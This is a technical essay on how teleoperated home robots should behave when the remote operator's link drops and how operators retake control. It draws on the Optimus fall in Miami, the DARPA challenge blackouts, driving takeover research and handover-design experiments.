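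A person leaning on the robot could fall if it let go or sank. By the same formula, a light robot can offer little support. A 70-kilogram person pushing sideways with a tenth of their weight would exert about 69 N, more than twice the force needed to tip the rigid robot. A wheeled base that weighed the same as that robot and extended 25 centimetres from its centre would resist about 74 N with its brakes on. Holding is still the best immediate response, but the danger grows as the person tires, so the robot should warn them aloud and call for help from someone nearby.

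A walking robot on a stair has to finish its step before it can stand still. If a 30-kilogram robot fell on a level floor and its centre of mass dropped 80 centimetres, the fall would release about 240 joules. Tumbling down a flight 2.5 metres high would add about 740 joules, and someone might be below. Standing on the stair is safer, but only while the battery lasts. NEO runs for about four hours on a full charge, so half a charge would last about two hours, probably longer with the robot standing still. An owner who depends on scheduled expert sessions may wait longer than that for help.

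These cases suggest that stopping can require judgement. A child pulling on a toy and an adult losing their balance may produce similar readings on the hand's force sensor, but the robot should let go of the toy and keep supporting the adult. The operator could choose the fallback before each risky step, while the link still works. The robot would store "hold" before offering its arm to someone and "loosen slowly" before handing over a toy. If the link then failed, the robot could follow the stored instruction without having to interpret the scene.

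### The Optimus fall in Miami

A Tesla Optimus fell backwards in public on the weekend of 6–7 December 2025 while handing out bottles of water at a company event in Miami. Coverage linked the fall to the robot's operator, but the video does not establish the cause.

The video shows the robot knocking over some bottles, raising both hands to its head and falling on its back. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025) describes the hand movement as a grasping motion, as if pulling something off its face, although the robot was not wearing anything there.

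Electrek inferred that a remote operator had taken off a VR headset and that the robot had copied the movement. SlashGear later went further, writing that the operator "apparently disconnected". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, wrote that what had happened was unknown and that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tesla also did not answer Gizmodo's questions about whether someone was operating the robot remotely, and none of these accounts includes an explanation from the company.

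If the robot did copy someone removing a headset, the link was still carrying commands when it raised its hands, so the fall may have had nothing to do with a lost connection. Notebookcheck suggests that the gesture shifted the robot's weight too quickly and tipped it over. The operator's equipment may also have stopped sending valid commands a moment later when the robot had no working fallback, or the robot's balance may have failed for another reason.

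A basic watchdog timer would not have prevented a fall caused by the gesture, because commands were still arriving. The operator's station would have had to detect that the headset was coming off and stop sending hand movements. The robot's controller could also have slowed or blocked a movement that threatened its balance. A home robot needs both protections, since an operator who is uncomfortable or interrupted may take off the headset mid-chore.

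### What makers publish about link loss

The features and specifications in 1X's *NEO* do not cover what the robot does when it loses its operator, including any timeout, any fallback posture or what the hand does with an object it is holding. Fortune (2026) reports that NEO sometimes falls over, but does not link the falls to the connection.

RoverNexus, a small supplier of teleoperation software that does not make home robots, is more explicit. It tells users that if the control connection or signal is lost, the robot stops and does not continue its last command. The owner of a humanoid in a kitchen would also need to know whether the robot keeps its balance and grip, and what it does if the battery runs low before anyone reconnects.

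## When should the robot carry on without its operator?

A robot should carry on without its operator when finishing its movement is less likely to cause harm than waiting. That depends on what it is holding, how well its software can handle the next few steps and how soon the operator will be back. For example, a robot holding a full pan above a tiled floor may do better to lower the pan onto the counter than to wait.

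### Between halting and finishing the chore

The smallest step beyond halting is for the robot to finish its current movement. If it is holding a mug 3 centimetres above the shelf when the link drops, it lowers the mug the rest of the way, opens its fingers and stops. The operator has already chosen the spot, so the software only has to follow a short path and detect contact.

Putting the object down somewhere else takes more judgement, because the robot has to find a clear surface within reach. Retreating means moving its arm or whole body away from the work, for instance to clear a doorway. Moving away can do harm, as in 2023, when a Cruise driverless car pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. To finish the chore, the robot needs all the skills it relied on the operator for.

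### Preparing a fallback before the link fails

Before each step, a robot can plan what it will do if the link drops. The software predicts where the operator's next command will leave the robot's hand, then searches for a safe way to finish from there, such as a clear path that leaves the glass on the counter and the robot balanced. If it finds one, it stores the plan and carries out the command. Otherwise it slows down or refuses the command, and the operator tries another route. When the watchdog timer runs out, the robot follows the latest stored plan.

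If the robot makes ten plans a second, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 5 centimetres between plans, so each plan has to work from anywhere along that stretch. A plan also goes out of date if a cat jumps onto the counter, so the robot has to check the path again before it moves and hold still if something is in the way.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies a similar idea to remote driving. The researchers asked what would happen if a remotely driven car lost its connection and stopped in its lane on a city street, with another vehicle behind it. They propose deciding where to allow remote driving based on which fallbacks the vehicle can perform there. A home robot following the same rule might carry a glass along the counter instead of straight across the room, so that it always has somewhere to set the glass down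 if the link drops.

Designers can also divide a chore at interruption points, where the robot can stop and leave everything stable. Between these points, it keeps going even without a link. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) demonstrates this with mining robots. A robot arm put a second robot, Stinger, in position and sent it a message to begin. The Wi-Fi then cut out. Stinger finished positioning its legs, waited for the network to return, reported that it was done and triggered the next step. The test recorded the order of events, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

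The table applies interruption points to moving a glass from the dishwasher to a shelf. The fallbacks are inferred, and no one has tested them in a home.

| When the link drops | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The empty hand is reaching into the rack | Stop | Nothing can fall, and pulling back might catch other dishes |
| The fingers have closed, but the glass still stands in the rack | Open the fingers and stop | The rack supports the glass |
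| The hand is carrying the glass over the floor | Hold briefly, then put the glass on the nearest clear counter | A drop would break it, and a wet grip may slip |
| The glass is resting on the shelf with the fingers still closed | Open the fingers, draw the hand back and stop | Only a short, simple movement remains |
| The glass is on the shelf and the hand is clear | Stop | This is an interruption point |

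### Learned policies that fill in for the operator

In robotics, a policy is a program that turns camera images and joint readings into the robot's next movement. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction such as "put the ducks on the plate". Engineers train them largely on recordings of people controlling robots.

A policy can cover gaps so short that the operator barely notices them. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides time into equal slots and expects one command from the operator's VR equipment in each. When some slots are empty, the policy generates a short movement that keeps every command that arrived and fills in the missing ones. A fresh command always takes priority. If the gap exceeds a preset limit, the robot holds its pose until the operator is back.

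The researchers argue that holding still or repeating the last command during a short gap causes pauses or outdated movement. They do not report a success rate for the gap-filling itself, but their policies completed whole laboratory tasks alone in 20 to 55% of attempts before additional training and 80 to 95% afterwards. A central server runs the policy for their robots. A home robot would need its policy on board to keep working through a router failure.

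Zhang and colleagues tested longer gaps in the toy duck experiment described earlier and in its simulated version with oranges. They compared an operator working alone, a policy working alone, and a program on the robot that switched control between the two. The table gives the results of ten trials for each method in each setting. Average times include only successful trials.

| Method | Success, simulation | Time (s) | Success, physical robot | Time (s) |
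|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, arm holds still during outages | 90% | 15 | 100% | 28 |
| Policy alone | 60% | 33 | 50% | 60 |
| Switching between them | 90% | 45 | 90% | 64 |

Switching greatly reduced the operator's work, to 20% of the steps in simulation and 27% on the physical robot. But holding still and waiting for the operator was at least as successful, and two to three times as fast. The outages were short and the duck on the table was in no danger, so waiting had almost no downside. The case for switching is stronger when outages are long or the operator has other robots to look after.

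People also supervised the physical trials and switched control by hand four times. Each method had only ten physical trials, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 98% with switching and 24 to 76% for the policy alone.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) went further in *Prompt2Auto* and let the robot finish the task. An operator used a remote robot arm to draw a treble clef on a whiteboard, and the software learned the shape from that single example. The operator then began another at a different size and angle, and the researchers cut the network partway through. The arm adjusted for the differences and completed the drawing by itself.

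The software predicts each small movement from the ones just before it. If it has learned several shapes, it compares the unfinished stroke with each and picks the closest match, which could be wrong if the stroke is very short. The treble clef was a demonstration, with no success rate over repeated trials. The researchers also acknowledge that the method struggles with sudden impacts and tasks that involve a lot of contact, both of which are common in housework.

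### Checking that conditions are still familiar

A learned policy will usually produce a movement even when the scene looks nothing like its training data, so the robot needs a separate check on whether to trust the policy. The check can measure how far the current situation is from the training examples, or detect signs that the work has stalled.

Yang and colleagues' method provides a measure of the first kind. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that gives each prediction together with an estimate of its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as the movement departs from the recorded example. Their stopping rule, however, has two conditions:

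stop when uncertainty ≥ limit, and distance to the end of the example ≥ 0 but within a set tolerance

The rule as written would not stop the arm if uncertainty were high halfway through a stroke, because the arm would still be far from the end point. That suits drawing, where the aim is to avoid overshooting the end. A robot carrying a glass should stop or switch to a simpler fallback as soon as uncertainty is too high, wherever its hand is.

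Zhang and colleagues' program looks for visual signs of trouble. It uses an image-recognition model to compare the camera picture with written descriptions of good and bad states, and it checks whether successive pictures have stopped changing. Unchanging pictures can mean that the job is finished or that the robot is stuck, so the program also considers progress towards the goal.

These signals were weak. In a set of ten recorded trials, the average score for "something is wrong" was 0.098 in the successful trials and 0.116 in the failed ones. On ten other simulated trials, the program predicted only two of the seven moments when an expert had switched control, and four of its six predictions matched no switch. A simpler set of rules caught three of the seven but raised 28 alerts. The signs of a failing network were much clearer than those of a failing policy, so a robot may be able to detect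 that it has lost its operator but unable to determine whether it can carry on alone.

### The blackouts at the 2015 DARPA finals

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the US Department of Defense's research agency, is the best-known test of robots on a deliberately bad link. At the trials in December 2013, the link alternated between good and bad minutes. According to *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023), it carried 1 megabit a second with 50 ms of delay each way in good minutes, and 100 kilobits a second with 500 ms in bad ones. DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, told Communications of the ACM that robots in the top half of the field made substantial progress even in the bad minutes.

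DARPA made the link between operators and robots much worse for the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015, to encourage the robots to work autonomously under human supervision (Krotkov et al., 2017, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*). Teams had an hour for eight tasks, which included driving a car, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

IWL supplied the equipment that imposed the network rules, which it describes in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. Outdoors, a robot could send its operators up to 300 megabits a second of video and 3D scans. Indoors, this fast channel opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. Teams did not know the schedule. The blackouts got shorter during the run and ended after 45 minutes, so a slow team had continuous video for its last 15 minutes.

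A separate two-way channel stayed open throughout, at 9,600 bits a second. Operators could still send commands such as "move forward two inches" during a blackout, but they could not see the result until the next burst. The finals tested how robots performed when operators lost most of their view, which is less severe than the complete link loss a router failure causes.

Teams adapted their software to the bursts. Some compressed a full set of images and scans so it could be sent in a third of a second, then sent it three times a second so that at least one complete set would get through. Others sent small test messages to detect when the fast channel had opened, then used the slow channel to tell the robot to start transmitting.

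Crowe (2015) reported in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* that only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. Falls, broken hardware and software errors affected that figure as well as the bad link, so it is not a success rate for working through blackouts.

RoboSimian, a robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, could carry out brief handling tasks by itself during blackouts, according to Tech Briefs. It used short routines in which contact triggered the next step, and force sensors in its wrists let it adjust to what it touched. The team from the research institute IHMC, which came second, relied on a person to help its robot locate objects. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), this slowed the robot down because the team had to wait through several blackouts. By 2026, IHMC's newer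 humanoid could go through doors and sort objects automatically in tens of seconds.

IWL observed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data and took this as a sign of greater autonomy. But the company was judging from network traffic, and better teams might also have written more efficient software. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* notes that the robots could walk, move an arm or grasp by themselves while people made all the high-level decisions. The finals therefore support letting a robot complete a short movement alone, but they are little evidence that it could plan the rest of a chore.

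Stopping also worked well for one team. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe how their robot estimated the forces acting on it to detect when it was about to push itself over. It once froze while using a drill, and the operator moved it back to a balanced position. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, also by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, presents this as a general strategy, in which the robot stops what it is doing and a remote supervisor steps in. This strategy depends on the supervisor still having a link to the robot.

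Unplanned outages can last longer than planned ones. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that one team lost its connection for at least six minutes in an area that should have had full communication. That was at least twelve times as long as the longest planned blackout.

### Lost-link procedures for drones and underground robots

Drones need a fallback because they cannot simply switch off in the air. Depending on its settings, a drone that loses its link may hover, fly back to its starting point or land. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule that would require operators who fly drones out of their sight to have procedures for lost links, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. VAI's *FAA reopens comment period on Part 108 BVLOS drone proposal* (2026) reported that the agency reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026.

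A drone can often climb above obstacles and fly home through open air, along a route its operator checked before take-off. A home robot has no equivalent route, because on the way back to its charger it may meet a closed door, a toy on the floor or a person who was not there when it set out.

Robots that explore tunnels routinely lose their links because rock blocks radio signals. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched underground courses for hidden objects. One leading team's operator could choose anything from direct teleoperation to full autonomy. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that the most effective mode was directed autonomy, in which the robots worked on their own but the operator could still assign them tasks. The robots could also drop small radio relays to extend the network. In a house, fixed access points would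 extend coverage to places where the signal is weak.

A retreat can also start when it shouldn't. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a walking robot whose software had a bug that triggered the command to return home too often, even when its supervisor had told it to keep exploring. The supervisor had to intervene more and more, and after 54 minutes gave up on autonomous exploration and steered the robot from point to point. A home robot that stopped doing the dishes whenever the Wi-Fi briefly dropped would be similarly frustrating, and each time it put something down unnecessarily, it could break it.

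### Hold the pan or put it down?

Suppose the link drops while a robot is holding a hot pan. For illustration, say the chance of a spill is 1% for every minute it holds on, and that it fails 2% of the time when it tries to put the pan down without its operator. A failure does as much harm as a spill, and the danger is over once the pan is on the counter. The same reasoning applies to a wet glass.

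The two risks are equal when

break-even wait = (put-down failure rate × harm of a failed put-down) / (spill risk per minute × harm of a spill)

With these numbers, the break-even wait is 2% divided by 1% per minute, or two minutes. Holding is better only if the operator is expected back sooner than that. The table shows the break-even wait under different assumptions.

| Spill risk per minute of holding | Put-down failure rate | Harm of a failed put-down compared with a spill | Break-even wait |
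|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Equal | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2% | Equal | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 2% | Equal | 24 seconds |
| 1% | 0.5% | Equal | 30 seconds |
| 1% | 10% | Equal | About 10 minutes |
| 1% | 2% | Half | 1 minute |
| 1% | 2% | Three times | 6 minutes |

The case for holding an object is stronger when the robot's grip is secure or when it can't put the object down reliably. The answers in the table vary by a factor of 50, so one fixed rule for every object would often be wrong. The risk of holding can also change during the outage, since a pan cools and motors warm up.

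The expected wait depends largely on how many operators are on duty, and it is hard to summarise in one average. Suppose nine outages in ten last 10 seconds and the tenth lasts an hour. The average is about six minutes, and a robot planning for a wait of that length would put the pan down at once, at a risk of 2%. Holding the pan until the operator returns has an average risk of about 4.7%. If the robot instead holds for one minute and puts the pan down only if the operator is still away, the risk falls to about 0.45%, because most outages end before it has to act and, in this example, any outage that lasts a minute is certain to be a long one.

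If the robot knows nothing about how long outages last, it can hold the pan for the break-even time, which is two minutes here, and then put it down. This is the solution to the ski-rental problem in computer science, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy them. Waiting is the best choice if the outage ends within two minutes, but in a longer outage the robot's total risk is about 4%, twice the 2% risk of putting the pan down immediately.

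### The objection that the operator was there for a reason

The main objection to carrying on is that the robot would be relying on the same software that needed an operator's help. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) makes this argument about cars. If a vehicle has no onboard automation that can drive it, nothing can safely continue the drive once the connection is lost.

The evidence supports this objection as it applies to finishing the chore. Zhang and colleagues' policy failed in half of its trials on the physical robot, with ducks on a clear table. At the DARPA finals, Atkeson and colleagues found that behaviours that had worked in the laboratory became unreliable after small changes. One team had trouble because its drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. If carrying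 on failed half the time and each failure did as much harm as a spill, the robot in the pan example would do better to hold if the wait was no longer than about 69 minutes.

Putting an object down may be far easier than the chore that required the operator. A robot might need help to free a lid stuck to a pan, but it can put both down together. It already has a grip on the object, and a clear stretch of counter leaves several centimetres for error. If it picked the object up a few seconds earlier, it may also be able to retrace its recorded path and put the object back, provided nothing has moved into the way.

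The robot cannot always put down what it is holding. If it called for help because glare had blinded its cameras, it may not be able to see the counter either. It may have no obvious way to put down a tangled blanket, and it cannot put down a person who is leaning on it. Stopping halfway through putting something down is also risky. Sun and colleagues found that dangerous stops clustered around picking up and putting down, so the robot should check that it can finish the movement before it starts.

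No experiment described here measured how often a home robot can safely put down an object after losing contact with its operator. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2%, a maker would need about 149 consecutive successful trials for each kind of object and surface it wanted to cover. The operator can make those trials easier to pass by marking a clear spot on the counter before lifting a glass, so the software only has to reach that spot, not choose it.

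## How long does an operator need to take over, and what goes wrong?

An operator who is free and already at the controls would probably need about 15 seconds to take over a robot they had not been watching. This estimate combines driving research with assumptions, because none of the robot experiments below timed a takeover by someone who had to connect first. Takeover time runs from the robot's request for help until the operator gives a correct, effective command. The table divides it into seven parts.

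| Part | What happens | Example (s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The robot's software detects that it needs help and sends an alert | 1 | Assumed |
| Assignment | The service finds a free operator | 0 | Assumes that one is waiting |
| Connection | The video and command links open | 2 | Assumed |
| Looking | The operator turns to the picture | 0.5 | Drivers in a simulator |
| Understanding | The operator works out where things are and what has gone wrong | 7 to 12 | People watching traffic videos |
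| First command | The operator's hands reach the controls and move | 1 | Drivers in a simulator |
| Correct command | The operator adjusts the first movement until it helps | 2 | Assumed |
| Total | | 13.5 to 18.5 | Calculated |

Assigning an operator can take longer than all the other steps combined, depending on how many operators are on duty. In the earlier hot pan example, where the robot had a 5% risk of a spill per minute, holding the pan was the better choice only if the wait was under 24 seconds. An 18.5-second takeover is just within that limit, but another ten seconds in a queue would exceed it, and the operator would still have to put the pan down.

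Robot research often leaves out takeover time. *AURA* (2026), which tests shared control for robots that travel through cities, assumes in its main figures that a person takes over instantly. Other experiments measure how long the operator steers, but the operator watches the robot throughout.

### Too late for a falling glass

A glass that falls from height h reaches the floor after

t = √(2h / g)

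where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From one metre, the fall takes about 0.45 seconds.

Even an operator already in control could not catch the falling glass. In the earlier delay budget, the picture takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the operator, and the command and the motors take another 0.09. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, the robot's hand would start to move after 0.44 seconds, when the glass was about 5 centimetres above the floor.

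A remote takeover can therefore help only if the robot can prevent a failure by itself until the operator is ready to act. If a wet glass is slipping through the robot's fingers at 1 millimetre per second and has 3 centimetres left to slip, the operator has 30 seconds to intervene. If the glass slips ten times as fast, the operator has only 3 seconds, so the robot has to tighten its grip or lower the glass without help.

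A robot can give its operator more time by requesting a takeover early. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites a driving study in which the system explained the problem 30 seconds before the critical situation, then, with 15 seconds left, asked the driver to take over. People generally preferred this to getting no early alert or getting the explanation and the request together. A robot that can stack plates but not wine glasses could send its alert two plates before it reaches the first wine glass, while it has nothing fragile in its hands.

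### Reacting in 3 seconds, understanding in 10

The largest body of evidence on takeovers comes from people sitting in the vehicle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control back from an automated car. The studies covered 4,556 participants, almost all in simulators, and provided 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

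Timing in these studies stopped when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button, even if that was the wrong response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, also ends takeover time at the driver's first conscious input. The 2.72 seconds therefore exclude any further wait for a correct command. They also exclude the time needed to assign and connect a remote operator, since a driver is already in the car.

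Some of the factors that changed drivers' takeover times also apply to a control room. Drivers holding a device, such as a phone, took 1.33 seconds longer than those with free hands. People were a second faster on their second takeover. Alerts with a sound or vibration shortened the takeover by about 1.4 seconds compared with purely visual ones, although only a few studies tested this. An operator who takes the headset off between calls would probably lose more time than a driver with a phone, and might miss an alert that appeared only inside the headset.

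Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to do it. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency, and the slowest result came from a study with a 60-second countdown. Drivers with long takeover times may therefore have chosen to wait, or may have been unable to act sooner.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides about the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that individual drivers could take much longer than average, and that the analysis did not measure how well they took over. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, so slower kinds of takeover are also less predictable.

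A remote operator has to build a picture of the scene from video alone. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on a similar task. 34 people watched animated videos, each 1 to 20 seconds long, filmed from the viewpoint of a moving car on a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars around it. They then placed the other cars on a map and indicated whether each was faster or slower than their own.

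The participants placed the cars more accurately after longer videos, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over, and 12 seconds was generally enough.

An operator who acted after 2.72 seconds and needed 7 seconds to learn the layout would spend more than 4 seconds moving the robot without knowing where everything was. Most objects in a kitchen stand still, so its layout should be easier to learn than that of traffic. But the operator also needs to see small details, such as whether the robot's fingers are around the stem of a glass or only touching it. The results for speed suggest that a crawling child or a dog would be harder to judge than the furniture.

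Lu and colleagues' participants had a clear picture with no network delay, and they didn't have to steer afterwards. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) notes that remote drivers find it very hard to judge speed, acceleration and slopes because they are not in the vehicle. Similarly, a robot's operator can't feel the robot leaning or a drawer about to come loose.

The simplest precaution is to start every takeover with the robot at rest. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out the steps for driverless cars, based on interviews with experts. The car alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation, and takes over once the car has reached that state. If a home robot did the same, the operator could look around for 20 seconds without the scene changing much, provided the robot could hold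 its position that long.

An operator's first movements can be inaccurate even when the robot starts from rest. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research in which drivers took up to 20 or even 40 seconds to regain full control. A robot could therefore keep its speed low for the first half-minute after a takeover.

### Why the robot's hand can jump

When the robot requests help, its hand may be closed around a glass at shoulder height while the operator's hand rests open in their lap. If the software then makes the robot match the operator's pose, the robot's arm drops and its fingers open.

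In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested takeovers on a laboratory robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. The robot first held an electric drill or a bread clip under the control of a learned policy. An operator wearing sensor gloves then took over three times in a row. The researchers ran ten trials, or 30 takeovers, for each combination of object and method. When the robot switched directly to the operator's hand pose, it often dropped the tool or let go of the drill's trigger.

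The remedy is to copy only the movement the operator makes after the takeover:

robot target = robot pose at takeover + (operator's pose now − operator's pose at takeover)

At the moment of takeover, the part in brackets is zero, so the robot stays as it is. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses this method for a robot hand that an operator controls with a glove. Li and colleagues use a refined version that tracks the fingertips, keeps the thumb and fingers lined up for pinching, and stops the fingers from colliding with each other. With the bread clip, the refined version reduced the sudden change in the hand command by 99.8% compared with direct switching, while a simple version of the formula reduced it by about 86%.

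Copying relative movement leaves a lasting difference between the operator's hand and the robot's. This could make fine work harder, so Li and colleagues also tested performance after the takeover, with two operators and ten trials per task. Operators picked up and placed small parts in 43 seconds with the refined method, compared with 53 with ordinary teleoperation, and had to repeat one grasp instead of eight. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten in ordinary teleoperation. The researchers say this was because the finger movements matched slightly less well and the operators had no sense of touch. With so few trials, the difference could also be due to chance.

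Another solution is to move the operator's controls into position before they take over. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) had robots do household tasks such as preparing breakfast bowls and making microwave popcorn. The operator's controls were small motorised copies of the robot's arms. While the robot worked alone, these copies followed the policy's commands, so they were already in nearly the right pose when the operator took hold of them. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a single control arm.

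NEO's handheld motion controllers have no motors to guide the operator's hands, so the operator would have to match the robot's pose unaided. In *EgoWild2Dex* (2026), the software compares the operator's pose with the robot's frozen command and switches control only when both the arm and the hand are within fixed tolerances. The robot then copies the operator's relative movements at a limited speed. A headset could help the operator match the pose by showing a transparent copy of the robot's hand to reach into.

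The robot can also hand over control gradually. On their two-armed robot, Ai and colleagues blend the two commands over 2 seconds:

command = (1 − s) × policy's command + s × operator's command

where s rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the two hands are 20 centimetres apart, the robot's hand drifts at 10 centimetres a second and moves about 4.4 centimetres in the 0.44 seconds before the operator's reaction can take effect. Without the blend, a hand limited to half a metre a second would cover the whole 20 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, too fast for the operator to intervene.

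Blending doesn't protect the grip, because if the operator's hand is open, the robot's fingers will still open, only more slowly. The robot should therefore keep its grip until the operator has closed their hand and then deliberately opened it. Ai and colleagues describe the motorised controls and the blend as parts of a complete system, so their results don't show how much each one helped.

### Which step is the robot on, and what is it holding?

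An operator who takes over halfway through a chore can see the current scene but not what the robot did beforehand. The robot's fingers may hide the object they are holding. A pan looks the same whether its lid is stuck or only resting on top, and a plate in the robot's hand could be going into the dishwasher or coming out. If the operator guesses wrong, the robot may put dirty plates in the cupboard or lift a pan by a loose lid.

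A short message can prevent some takeover problems. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated driverless cars on one screen. Each car displayed a timer, a coloured border and a text explaining why it had stopped. The participants decided which cars needed help and passed those to an imaginary second operator rather than driving them themselves. They sent help 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not.

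So the participants relied heavily on the car's own report. That works well if the report is right. If a robot picks up a knife and misidentifies it as a spoon, its message could mislead the operator, so the message should include a close-up picture of each hand.

Reports also have to stay current. More than half of the unnecessary interventions in Bogg and Birrell's experiment happened while a passenger was getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see the passenger's progress, and one said they began to suspect a fault as time passed. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to step in. A robot waiting for a pan to cool should therefore keep reporting why it is waiting, or an operator may intervene unnecessarily.

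A replay could supply the missing history. If the robot stored the last 20 seconds of video and played them at four times normal speed, the operator would need 5 seconds to see where the plate came from and how the fingers closed around it. The experiments described here did not include replays, and a replay would delay the operator's look at the live scene. It would also need a clear border or label, because an operator who mistook it for live video would react to past events.

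The operator could then confirm the essentials before the robot accepts any movement commands, for example by selecting "glass, right hand" from a short list. This would add a second or two but would reveal a misunderstanding before the robot moved.

### When nobody has control, or two controllers do

A takeover can also fail because the operator is mistaken about whether they or the robot is in charge. If a request for help gets lost, the robot waits for the operator, who assumes that it has paused by itself. The operator would probably do nothing, since Bogg and Birrell's participants left a car alone in 94% of the cases where it did not ask for help.

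The opposite error, believing that they still control the robot when the software does, is more dangerous. The operator may rest their hands as the software starts to move the arm, or push against a movement they did not expect.

Acknowledgements reduce the problem but cannot eliminate it. If the operator accepts control and the robot confirms, the confirmation can get lost, and so can the reply to the confirmation. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals' Problem. Over a link that can lose any message, no number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain that they agree.

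A designer can still make sure that the robot doesn't move when it and the operator's station disagree about who is in control. The robot keeps the only valid record of who is in control. The station sends no movement commands until it has received the robot's confirmation, and the robot's policy stays off from the moment the robot accepts the operator. If the confirmation gets lost, the robot waits for commands while the station waits for the confirmation, and the robot stays still until one of them tries again.

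A handover can also fail because of how the message is worded. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, a foot pedal toggles control between the policy and the operator. This works when the pedal is connected directly to the system, but over the internet, a station that received no reply might send the toggle again, and the second message would undo the first. An instruction such as "give control to operator 12" avoids this because it has the same result however many times it arrives.

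Only one controller should be able to command the motors at a time. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, the policy and the operator both produce commands all the time, but the software forwards only one set. On Ai and colleagues' two-armed robot, touching either grip transfers control of both arms, the body, the wheels and the grippers together. If only the arms were transferred, the operator might be lowering a glass onto the counter while the policy drove the robot away.

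Some systems deliberately blend the operator's commands with the policy's. *SAPS* (2026) tested both this approach and a full takeover with 14 people, and added a case study in a user's home. When commands are blended, an operator who sees the arm drift may not know whether to correct their own input or wait for the policy to adjust.

A cue felt through the controls could help the operator notice a change. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), 33 people controlled two robot arms through handles that gave a signal they could feel when the robot's software intervened. The experiment compared different kinds of assistance, so it does not isolate the effect of that signal.

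People in the home also need to know who is in control. NEO's ear rings change colour when an expert is connected, but a connected expert may only be watching. A resident who wants to take a knife out of the robot's reach would need to know, at a minimum, whether the robot is working alone, an operator is moving it, or it is holding still and waiting. A light could show the current state, and the robot could announce each change aloud, since someone at the sink may have their back to it.

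### After the link comes back

A reconnection is a new takeover, even if the same operator returns after two seconds. During the gap, the operator's hand may have moved and the robot may have carried out its fallback. For example, if the robot put a glass it was holding on the counter, an operator who believes the robot is still holding it could sweep the arm into the glass.

The robot may also act on an outdated plan. A learned policy usually plans several movements at once. On Ai and colleagues' single-armed robot, it carries out eight movements in about a quarter of a second, then plans again. The software discards any unfinished plan when the operator takes over and again when the operator lets go. The robot then holds still until the policy has made a new plan from the current picture. If it continued with the old plan, it might finish reaching for a mug that the operator had just moved.

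The way their design returns control to the robot would be unsafe over the internet. The controls detect touch, and the robot returns to its policy shortly after the operator lets go. The software also treats a touch signal more than half a second old as a release. This is reasonable on a wired bench, where the operator is standing there, but in a remote system a dropped link would look like a release, and the robot would resume the task it had needed help with. A remote robot should restart its policy only after an explicit message, and use its fallback if messages from the operator stop.

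An unstable link could make control switch back and forth. Zhang and colleagues' toy duck system, which switches between an operator and a policy, limits this in two ways. The program's score for a switch has to reach 0.40 to trigger one, then fall below 0.30 before it can trigger another. The physical robot also waits about two-thirds of a second after each switch before it allows the next. That delay is long enough to stop rapid switching but much too short for a person to understand a new scene. A home robot should probably wait until the link has been steady for several seconds before it offers control to an operator again.

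Two operators can also end up controlling the same robot. If the first operator's connection drops, the service may assign a second operator before the first one's station automatically reconnects. If both then send commands and their hand positions differ by 10 centimetres, the robot's target would jump between two places many times a second and the arm would shake.

The procedure proposed below combines these precautions. It is based on the methods above, but the experiments did not test it as a whole.

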